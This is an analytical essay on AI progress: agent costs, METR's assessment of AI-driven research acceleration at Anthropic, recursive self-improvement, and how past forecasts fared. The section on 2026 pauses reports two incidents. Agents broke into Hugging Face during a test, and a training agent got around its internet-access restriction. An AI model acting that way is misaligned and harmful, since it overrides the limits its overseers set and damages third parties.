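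### What it costs to run an agent on a long task

METR tries to measure the best a model can do, so it lets agents use computing power until their results stop improving. Ord points out in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that the time horizon could then keep growing partly because each attempt gets more expensive. He calculates an hourly cost by dividing the agent's cost for a task by the number of hours a human needs to do it.

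Using a METR chart from 2025, he found that o3 cost about $350 an hour on 90-minute tasks, its full horizon, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Each attempt at such a task cost about $525, compared with $180 for the engineer, and o3 failed half the time. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour ones. Other agents were far cheaper, such as Grok 4, which cost $13 an hour near the limit of its ability.

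Models on the chart with longer time horizons tended to cost more per hour. Ord regards this as moderate evidence that part of METR's trend comes from unsustainable spending on each task. The sample was small, and he warns that the true costs of OpenAI's models could be several times lower because METR had only estimated their prices.

Epoch AI replied that the cost of reaching any *given* level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens to reach the same score, at about a third of the cost. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that AI prices had fallen 13-fold over the previous year. Benchmarks may exaggerate these savings, because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on tests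 than elsewhere.

If both are right, high costs mainly delay the use of a new ability, and that delay alone doesn't change the doubling time. An agent that costs three times as much as a person when it first reaches some horizon would cost the same as the person after about six months if costs fall tenfold a year, or eight months if they fall fivefold.

If the starting price kept rising relative to a person's wages, the affordable horizon would take longer to double. For example, if the ratio of price to wages doubled every year while the cost of a given ability fell tenfold, the delay before each new horizon became affordable would grow by 3.6 months a year. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months in METR's tests would then double every 4.7 months at a price people would pay. Ord's charts are too old and contain too few models to show whether this is happening now. METR could help answer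 that by publishing the horizon each model reaches at a fixed fraction of the human cost.

### The pauses of 2026

Companies can also slow down on purpose. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

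OpenAI paused training again in September, after an agent it was training got around a restriction on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that the company was pausing other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

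The August pause at OpenAI is over. The September pause has probably ended at least in part, since Epoch AI published tests of a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. But OpenAI could have done most of the work on that model before the September pause, so training may not be back to normal.

If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, even a two-week pause that halts all progress would leave it only about 8% shorter than it would otherwise have been, far too small a difference for METR to detect. A six-month pause would leave it about a third as long. Either pause would delay growth, which would then continue at its old rate unless the company used the time to catch up. Pauses would lengthen the doubling time only if companies repeated them regularly or adopted permanent safeguards that slowed every training run. A pause at one company also affects the leading horizon less if its rivals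 keep training.

### Which figures would show a slowdown first

Orders and spending plans should change first, because companies commit the money before they install the chips. Spending is projected to rise from nearly $700 billion in 2026 to over $1 trillion in 2027, an increase of at least 43%, while the hyperscalers' spending has recently grown about 70% a year. The two totals may cover different companies, and the 2027 figure is only a minimum, but if plans for 2027 stayed near $1 trillion, that would be an early sign of slower growth.

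The next sign would come from the capacity chipmakers add each quarter. If its growth fell from 2.5-fold a year to twofold and stayed there after Nvidia's new chips arrived, OpenAI and Anthropic could keep growing fourfold a year only by using up their remaining headroom sooner. The two companies' compute spending is a more direct measure. If its growth fell from three- or fourfold a year to twofold at both, that would be hard to reconcile with a doubling time of 3.6 months. Chips take up to about six months to go from sale to operation, and training a model takes months more, so a slowdown in chip orders might not appear in METR's chart until a year later.

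Reinforcement learning could slow down without any of these warnings. Total compute could keep quadrupling even after the compute for reinforcement learning, which drove the recent gains, can no longer grow faster than the rest. Detecting this would require knowing what share of its training compute each company uses for reinforcement learning, which none of them publishes.

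## Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

AI companies may be unable to keep expanding training compute and reinforcement learning at recent rates. Progress could still continue at the same pace, or even speed up, if AI did enough of the research. AI already does some of it, but people dispute how much this speeds up the overall effort and whether the effect is self-reinforcing.

AI speeding up its own development is usually called *recursive self-improvement*, but METR (2026) points out in a July note that people mean very different things by the term. Some apply it to any feedback from better models to better research. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI research that needs no people.

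### From AI-written code to a faster company

An AI system can write most of a company's code without making its research much faster. Suppose an engineer needs ten hours to write a program. An agent now writes 80% of it, she writes the rest in two hours, and she spends four hours checking the agent's part. Coding takes her six hours instead of ten, so it is 1.7 times as fast. If coding is 40% of her job and everything else takes as long as before, her total output grows by a factor of

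1 / (0.6 + 0.4/1.7) ≈ 1.2

A better agent might make coding ten times as fast. If someone spends 40% of her working time coding and the rest of her work doesn't speed up, her output would then grow by a factor of 1 / (0.6 + 0.04), or about 1.6. Even instant coding would raise it by a factor of only about 1.7.

The company's research speeds up less than its engineers' work does, because research also needs computing power for experiments. If labor has a weight of one third, as in the earlier model of the research feedback loop, multiplying labor by some factor multiplies research effort by the cube root of that factor.

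| | AI writes 80% of the code | Coding is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of coding | 1.7 times | 10 times |
| One worker's output | 1.2 times | 1.6 times |
| Company's research effort | 1.06 times | 1.16 times |

If research effort rises by 16% and stays there, the company speeds up slightly, but only once. A self-sustaining loop would need a further rise with each new generation of models.

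The calculation may understate AI's effect, because it assumes that people keep doing the same work in the same proportions. One Anthropic researcher told METR that some experiments were never run because the programming alone would have taken a day or two. Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that staff now test many more of their ideas. The calculation covers only how much faster people do the old work, so it leaves out experiments that nobody would have run before.

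### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic said in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged. Tom's Hardware notes that this figure and the others published with it are self-reported and unaudited, and that they came out days after Anthropic filed to go public. Anthropic also reported that its engineers were contributing eight times as many lines of code per day as in earlier years. It cautioned in *When AI builds itself* that this increase was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

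Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, thinks the eightfold rise in code is still very informative. He finds that if each line is as good and as concise as before, every standard economic model he tried implies that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output. A simple formula shows how he could get such a result. If code has a weight of 40% in research output, eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^0.4, or about 2.3. Other people at METR disagree with him.

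The gain of 2.3 is larger than the 1.7 from instant coding in the earlier example because this formula allows extra code to replace other work. For example, an engineer might run 20 quick experiments instead of spending a week deciding which one to run. The result depends heavily on whether the code is as good as human-written code. If agents write four lines where a person would have written one, useful code has only doubled, and the gain falls from 2.3 to 1.3.

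Anthropic has also asked its staff how much more productive AI makes them. Todd gives the answers for two models from early 2026, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* gives the later ones. The last column converts each answer into research effort, again giving labor a weight of one third.

| Model | Staff's own estimate | Implied research effort |
|---|---|---|
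| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 times (median) | 1.3 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4 times (geometric mean) | 1.6 times |
| Claude Mythos 5 | about 6 times | 1.8 times |
| Best internal model, October 2026 | about 12 times | 2.3 times |

The October figure comes from informal Slack polls where staff voted with emoji. METR treated it as very weak evidence. People are poor judges of their own speed with AI, and the heaviest users are the most likely to answer.

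Ryan Greenblatt estimated that AI made Anthropic's staff 1.6 times as productive, far below their own estimate of 4 times. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a true factor of four would mean that Anthropic was indifferent between its present situation and one in which its technical staff had no AI but did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The article calls this very unlikely.

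Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents gave a median estimate that AI made them three times as fast, but they reported that the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. Someone who builds ten small tools in the time one used to take is ten times as fast, but the value of their work rises by less than that if they had little need for the other nine.

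Anthropic has tried to measure AI's role more directly by rating how much of its research and development Claude "leads", meaning that it does the work under human supervision. In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic put the share at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. It used its own models to make these ratings. If the 26% took no human time and nothing else had changed, the same staff could do about 1.35 times as much work (1/0.74).

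Two data points are too few to extrapolate from. The share would reach about 50% by February 2027 if it grew linearly, but would be above 90% by then if it followed an S-curve with a ceiling of 100%. The last 10% could also take longer than the first 90% if it consists of decisions about what is worth researching.

OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. This claim is about what one system can do, so it doesn't show how much faster OpenAI's models are improving.

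### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best outside evidence on the pace of development across a whole company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on training, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

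METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The data included unreleased Anthropic models. The Indian Express reports that METR calls three of them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and that their training ended between July and October. METR dated each unreleased model from when most Anthropic employees could use it. It saw the models' benchmark scores but didn't try the models itself.

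The unreleased models matter because a single good release can look like a change of pace. Suppose scores had been rising by 10 points a year. If the pace doubles in October 2025, scores rise by another 10 points by April 2026. They rise by the same amount if the pace stays constant but a large model adds a one-time 5 points in April. The two cases differ only after that, and by October 2026 scores have risen by 20 points in the first case and 15 in the second.

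Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point about the real data in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The newer internal models make it much harder to believe that Claude Mythos was a one-time jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged, which a reader could argue from the public models alone. Adding the internal models also raised the estimate from the 1.7 Anthropic gave when it released Claude Haiku 5.5.

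Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic's models were getting better at clearly defined tasks at roughly double the pace of the base period, which ran from March 2024 to October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. They attributed most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI. They saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but they weren't confident about this.

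The result seems to have surprised METR too. According to its summary, METR had expected diminishing returns and the dependence on training compute to make a large acceleration unlikely unless some other input grew remarkably fast. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### How firm the 1.9 is

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the analysts' choice of models or their assumptions about the benchmarks. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

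According to Bot Mutiny, the estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offers two explanations. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make part of the later rise an artifact. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make a scale based on everyone's models less suitable for measuring Anthropic's progress. These explanations have nearly opposite implications for the 1.9 estimate, and the published evidence isn't enough to tell which is right.

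A slow base period would also exaggerate the change. METR lists this among the reasons its estimate may be too high. If Anthropic's normal pace was 25% faster than its average from March 2024 to October 2025, the acceleration is a factor of 1.5 instead of 1.9.

Catching up with rivals could have a similar effect, because a company that starts behind can copy methods others have shown to work. If Anthropic had been six months behind the leading models in October 2025 and level with them a year later, it would have made 18 months of progress in 12, or 1.5 times the leaders' pace, even if the frontier had not sped up. Catching up could explain the whole 1.9 only if Anthropic had started about 11 months behind. That is implausible, at least for software engineering, because Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest 50% horizon on METR's chart in November 2025.

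METR's time horizons are another way to check whether Anthropic's progress has sped up. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled every 113 days. If Anthropic had then progressed twice as fast, a model released in early September 2026 would have had a horizon of about 170 hours. METR reported about 40 hours for recent models including GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's best public model at the time was close to Astra on Epoch AI's index of public models. That index has also kept rising at about the same rate, 14 points a year.

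METR's change of task suite or the lead that unreleased models have over public ones may explain part of the mismatch. AECI also covers much more than software. Still, no public measure yet shows a doubling of pace, so the case for it relies on Anthropic's internal data and METR's reading of them.

The true acceleration could also be higher than 1.9. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' practical impact. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which makes the newest models' scores closer together.

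### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR inferred AI's share partly by ruling out other causes. It is confident that training compute, the most obvious alternative, didn't start growing faster. Interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace. METR also had data on staffing, past gains in algorithmic efficiency and which employees had contributed to which advances. The 80% is still a subjective judgment about October 2026, and METR thinks other factors probably played a large role in the first months of the acceleration, in late 2025.

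Anthropic's staff disagree on the answer. One told METR that hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speedup. Rapid revenue growth lets a company hire more people, buy more data and run more experiments, all of which would speed up research even without AI's help. METR's statement about training compute doesn't rule out these causes.

The table multiplies the part of the pace above 1 by different AI shares. For example, if the pace is 1.9 and AI's share is 80%, AI contributes 80% of 0.9, or 0.72, which makes research about 1.7 times as fast.

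| Overall acceleration | If AI causes half of it | If AI causes 80% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.2 |
| 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.6 |

There is a further reason to doubt the upper values. If compute's contribution to progress didn't grow, better algorithms and data must account for the whole increase. With Tadepalli's estimate that software supplied 46% of past progress, the overall pace is

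0.54 + 0.46 × (speedup of software progress)

For the overall pace to rise 1.9-fold, software progress would have to be about three times as fast as before. For AI alone to raise the overall pace 1.7-fold, software progress would have to be about 2.6 times as fast. Even if the staff poll is accurate and AI makes every employee 12 times as productive, research effort would rise 2.3-fold, assuming labor has a weight of one third, and the overall pace would rise only 1.6-fold.

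METR's conclusion and the usual assumptions about research are therefore hard to reconcile, and at least one of them may be wrong. Labor may count for more than a third. With a weight of one half, a 12-fold uplift would give an overall pace of 2.1, and a sixfold uplift would give 1.7. AI may also help researchers choose better experiments, which a calculation based on the quantity of labor misses. Or the share due to AI may be well below 80%, in which case inputs such as hiring would explain more of the acceleration, and it would be less likely to continue by itself.

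The evidence that AI has sped up Anthropic's work overall is stronger than the evidence for any particular speedup. A factor between 1.2 and 1.7 fits both METR's data and the constraints on research better than more extreme estimates do.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. It removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the removed material. An outsider would need these figures to repeat the calculation above with actual values instead of borrowed ones.

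METR could disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence, but not what the evidence was. It adds that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so publishing it might not have ended the argument.

Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but said AI's effect was hard to quantify exactly. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

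METR disclosed two possible sources of bias in its work. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR could also lose future access to a company if it criticizes that company's redactions. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer.

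### The threshold of twice the old pace

The exact factor matters to Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic reaches this threshold if overall progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much, and if the increase plausibly comes from AI automating research, not from more computing power or other inputs.

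Anthropic's estimates have moved closer to this threshold over the year. In its February risk report, the company concluded that the risk was low, but METR (2026) judged in May that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. According to METR, the staff survey cited in the report had too few respondents and coarse questions, and Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

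In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. According to Benzinga (2026), it had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were saturating. In the private version of the report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two times and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR used one of the private indicators to calculate a speedup of 1.97 times.

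METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, and finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In early November, in the document it filed before selling shares, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

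Much of this disagreement is about which past period to use as the baseline. METR's factor of about two compares the present with an average over 19 months, while Anthropic's policy refers to the *fastest* rate the company sustained. If Anthropic once sustained a pace 25% above that average, the factor falls from 1.9 to 1.5, well short of the threshold.

But AI had already begun to help during METR's base period, so the pace then was faster than it would have been without AI. If AI raised the average pace in that period by 10%, the acceleration relative to a company without AI is a factor of 2.1. Anthropic could resolve most of this uncertainty by publishing its yearly growth rates since 2022, which would reveal little about how it achieved them.

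### Research that agents do alone

AI still helps Anthropic mostly by assisting people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described signs that it might soon.

Some internal tests show more dramatic gains. Anthropic gives new models a piece of training code to speed up. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A gain that large is possible only if the original code was very inefficient. The Decoder reports that agents made only small contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, where volunteers had already found most of the easy improvements. Companies carefully optimize the code for their largest training runs, so the speedrun is probably the better guide to how much agents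 could improve that code.

Engineering is also only part of research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions gave similar results.

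Two papers are a very small sample, and stronger models have come out since. But the result fits METR's finding that models were better at coding than at tasks that require judgment. If agents can implement any idea quickly but can't tell which results matter, progress still depends on how fast people can judge those results, and faster agents give them more to judge. In that case, AI can speed up its own development for a while, but the loop can't sustain itself.

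### How strong the feedback has to be

A large speedup from AI today doesn't show that the pace of progress will keep rising. Suppose each new generation of models makes research effort 30% more productive, but ideas become harder to find, which cuts progress per unit of effort by 20%. The pace then rises by 4% per generation (1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04). If each generation adds only 20% to productivity, the pace falls by 4%. In either case, AI could already be making research 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

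*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by nine economists including METR's Tom Cunningham, separates the effects through which AI could speed up its own development and examines whether they are strong enough together for "self-sustaining acceleration". In a note for METR, Cunningham and a coauthor write that the most uncertain link is how much the rate of algorithmic progress rises as models improve.

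They list several ways in which an acceleration could begin and then fade. A shortage of data, or of computing power for training models, running them or doing experiments, could become a bottleneck. AI could also improve at research without improving as much at anything else. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their numerical estimates are a rough first draft, and so are weak evidence for either a coming explosion or a safe margin.

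METR's 1.9 can't measure this strength either. It is the ratio of two average rates, so a single step up to a faster pace could produce it as easily as a pace that is still rising. Anthropic's successive figures don't show a rise. Anthropic reported at least 1.5 with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and then 1.7 with Haiku 5.5, before METR arrived at 1.9. The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 came from adding newer models to an estimate of the same acceleration.

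### What would show that the loop is strengthening

The clearest evidence would be a pace that keeps rising *within* the period since October 2025. Suppose the old rate was 14 points a year, like that of Epoch AI's public index. At a constant 1.9 times that rate, scores rise by about 13 points in each half-year. If the pace was instead 1.5 times the old rate in the first half-year and 2.3 times in the second, scores rise by 10.5 points and then 16. Both cases give the same total after a year, and they differ by less than 3 points at the midpoint, a difference that one unusually good or bad model could hide.

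Another year of data would help distinguish a constant pace from a rising one. A constant pace would add about 27 points to the index by October 2027, while a pace that kept rising by the same steps would add 49. Anthropic would need harder benchmarks to measure the difference, because a saturated index would flatten even while the models were improving fastest.

Even if progress sped up, AI might not be the cause. The case for AI would be much stronger if staff numbers and computing power for experiments grew no faster than before, and if several companies showed the same pattern, since they can't all be catching up with one another. Companies could publish these growth rates as an index, with the first year set to 100, without revealing their actual spending or methods.

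An experiment would give a more direct answer. A company could randomly assign its newest model to half of its research teams for three months while the others kept the previous one, and give every team the same number of chips. It would then count only the improvements that still worked in a large training run. The difference between the two groups, such as 30% more improvements from the teams with the newer model, would measure the link that Cunningham and his coauthors consider most uncertain. Repeating the experiment with each new model would show whether the gain from one generation to the next was growing or shrinking. Teams share their discoveries, and many researchers would resent having to use the older model, so the result would probably understate the difference.

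## How earlier predictions have fared

People on most sides of this dispute have published forecasts with dates, and METR's results are now recent enough to check several of them against. The main comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September 2026 and has a 50% horizon of about 40 hours according to the TH2 update by Kinniment and colleagues.

### Forecasts made in 2025

At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt saw fairly good arguments for very fast progress that year, because companies were expanding reinforcement learning and attempting much larger training runs. A fast year would have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. When he reviewed the year's progress that month in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), GPT-5 had just come out with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and the larger training runs had produced no very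 large jumps. The horizon passed eight hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, about six months late.

Greenblatt then forecast a doubling time of about 170 days for the next two years, which would lead to a two-week horizon around the start of 2028. He also cut his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. A commenter asked whether he was inferring too much from a single model release. In hindsight he probably was, because the horizon doubled about every 112 days from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

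He gave a 25% chance that AI would manage month-long tasks at 80% success by the start of 2028. If Astra's 80% horizon is about 8 hours, a fifth of its 50% horizon, and horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, AI would reach a work month around the start of 2028, so the chance now looks like about 50%.

Greenblatt also described a disagreement with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Greenblatt saw a 10% or 15% chance that the curve would bend upward enough for doublings to average 85 days, half his 170, before AI reached that same milestone. Kokotajlo put the chance at about 35%. Doublings have averaged 112 days so far, between 85 and 170, so the disagreement isn't settled yet.

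*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, was further off on task length. According to Naam, a chart released with the scenario showed AI completing, by late 2026, tasks that take people months. Two work months are 334 hours, more than eight times Astra's horizon. But the scenario's creators graded its predictions for 2025 and found that progress had been roughly 65% to 75% as fast as predicted. At that rate, an event predicted for April 2027, two years after publication, would happen 8 to 13 months late, between December 2027 and May 2028.

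Scores varied widely across the graded items, which a single percentage doesn't show. The prediction for uplift scored badly, partly because it started from too high an estimate. One reader of the AI Futures Project's grading found this strange because they expected uplift to rise along with the coding horizon. Another pointed out that several horizon curves had circulated, including an original one with an error and separate curves for Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland. How well the scenario did on horizons depends on which curve you grade.

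Anthropic made a bolder forecast in March 2025, when it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. By this it meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including engineering. Greenblatt explained his doubts in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. The deadline hasn't quite passed, but METR found in October 2026 that AI still contributed to Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people.

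METR made the cautious forecast of 2025. Kwa and colleagues extended the trend since 2019 and got a central date of mid-2029 for a horizon of one work month. If growth instead followed the 2024–2025 trend, they expected that horizon in 2027 or possibly late 2026. They reasonably had little confidence in the faster trend because it was based on only seven leading models, but that trend now looks like the better predictor.

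### Forecasts for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. She had extended the long-run trend and added a few hours in case the recent speed-up was real.

Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra called this forecast much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached a time horizon of about 12 hours. She didn't take that number literally, because the measurement was so noisy, but she found the results on individual tasks convincing. METR's suite had 19 software tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Agents had also written a C compiler and moved a large game to a new platform. The results were imperfect,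 but each project would take a person weeks or months. She now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

Astra reached the 80th percentile of her January forecast almost four months before the end of the year. If the horizon has kept doubling every 3.6 months since then, it will be about 85 hours at the end of December, much closer to her March guess than to her January one.

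Another of Cotra's January forecasts has held up much better. She expected the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index to rise from 154 to 169 during the year, and Astra scored 166 in September. At the rate Naam uses, five index points per doubling of the time horizon, a 15-point rise implies three doublings, from Claude Opus 4.5's 4 hours 49 minutes to about 39 hours. This forecast was inconsistent with her horizon forecast because she had extended the index at its recent pace but the horizon at something close to its long-run pace.

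The Forecasting Research Institute instead asked specialists and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) to predict the 80% horizon. Both groups' median forecast for the end of 2026 was about 3.5 hours. Claude Mythos Preview reached about 4 hours in the spring, and Astra's would be about 8 if the usual ratio holds. Apparently, neither general forecasting skill nor knowledge of the field was enough to predict such fast progress.

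### Forecasts of AI's effect on research

Greenblatt expected AI to make research 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year, according to Mowshowitz. METR's central figures for Anthropic imply about 1.7 times. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that METR's findings changed the minds of some experts who had thought this kind of acceleration was further off. Mowshowitz considers the acceleration several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline, so that scenario, which overestimated the speedup from AI in 2025, may have underestimated it by late 2026.

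It is too early to say that Greenblatt was wrong, though. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. If AI caused less of that acceleration than METR thinks, AI's true effect could be within Greenblatt's range.

Data from OpenAI also fit his forecast. The company asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. With the weights assumed earlier, one third for labor and two thirds for computing power, losing 40% of the staff cuts research effort by about 16%, so agents worth that loss make research about 1.19 times as fast. The answer about computing power implies a speedup of about 1.27 times. These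 are stated preferences at a different company, so they can't refute METR's estimate, but they are a good reason not to treat 1.7 as settled.

### What skeptics predicted

Skeptics have made fewer forecasts that can be scored. A commenter on Witkin's article in Transformer recalled that some critics had expected the exponential trend not to appear outside software, and named Marcus as one of them from memory. METR examined other fields in July 2025 and found similar exponential trends, so the prediction looks wrong, at least for tasks that a benchmark can score. Witkin, however, doesn't accept those benchmarks as independent confirmation.

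The reader also asked Witkin to write down how far he expected the trend to carry over to other work. Witkin said he was busy and would consider it, but didn't promise to do it. His one claim that METR could test is that people recruited and paid differently would finish its tasks faster. His broader position, that the chart should change nobody's view of the pace of progress, is not a testable prediction.

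A narrower skeptical expectation, that progress would look less impressive on messier work, has done better. Critics implied this when they complained that METR's tasks were too tidy, and Newsroom America reports that models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. But nobody seems to have predicted how large the difference would be.

The essay *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* makes a dated prediction, but it can't be confirmed for another three years. The essay also argues that AI progress is slow and incremental, not an exponential faster than Moore's Law. That is already false on METR's tests, where the long-run doubling time of the time horizon has never been much more than seven months, compared with about two years for Moore's Law. However, the essay is about intelligence in general, which a time horizon doesn't measure.

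The one quantitative forecast of a plateau, from the S-curve paper, put the ceiling too low.

### Did simple extrapolation win?

Measuring each error in doublings makes the horizon forecasts easier to compare. The row for Kwa and colleagues starts from o3's 110-minute horizon and adds a doubling every 207 days. The row for Greenblatt's second forecast starts from GPT-5's horizon on the enlarged suite.

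| Forecast | Made | Predicted 50% horizon | METR's result | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, fast case | early 2025 | 8 hours, August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 1.8 too high |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | 334 hours or more, late 2026 | 40 hours | at least 3 too high |
| Kwa and colleagues, trend since 2019 | 2025 | 10 hours, September 2026 | 40 hours | 2 too low |
| Greenblatt, 170-day doublings | August 2025 | 18 hours, September 2026 | 40 hours | 1.2 too low |
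| Cotra, median | January 2026 | 24 hours, end of 2026 | 40 hours by September | at least 0.7 too low |

A forecast of steady exponential growth would have been more accurate than the 2025 forecasts of rapid progress or a prediction of a plateau, but only with the right growth rate. Extrapolating the growth rate since 2019 underestimated progress by about as much as the boldest forecasts overestimated it.

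Greenblatt's post makes it possible to test different slopes with only what people knew in August 2025. He listed three doubling times, each from a different stretch of METR's data. Starting from GPT-5's horizon of 3 hours 34 minutes, they lead to these values for September 2026:

| Data used | Doubling time | Implied horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend | 210 days | 13 hours |
| 2024 only | 185 days | 15 hours |
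| 2025 only, up to August | 135 days | 27 hours |

The most recent data did best, and even they gave too low a number.

But extrapolating from the latest data would have worked badly in 2023. Lee gives horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 and 4 minutes for GPT-4, which is three doublings in about a year. Anyone who extended that pace to May 2024 would have predicted about 45 minutes for GPT-4o, whose actual horizon was less than 10. Recent data have given better predictions lately because growth sped up and then stayed fast. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts that the pace will drop in 2026 or 2027, and if it does, the long-run trend will start to predict better again.

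Greenblatt and Cotra also seem to have overcorrected. Greenblatt had been too optimistic about 2025, and Cotra had been too optimistic about most of the benchmark scores she forecast for that year. Both then forecast too low a horizon. Two people are a very small sample, but their record suggests that one year falling short of expectations is weak evidence that the next will too.

### Scoring by real work

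On real work, the most cautious forecasts were the most accurate. The success rates that OpenAI published for October 2026 imply a 50% horizon of roughly 2 hours 13 minutes on its researchers' own tasks. Cotra's forecast of 24 hours is about 11 times that, and the extrapolated long-run trend is more than four times as high. At 80% success, Naam's adjusted figure for OpenAI is 16 minutes, and the supposedly cautious median forecast of 3.5 hours is about 13 times that.

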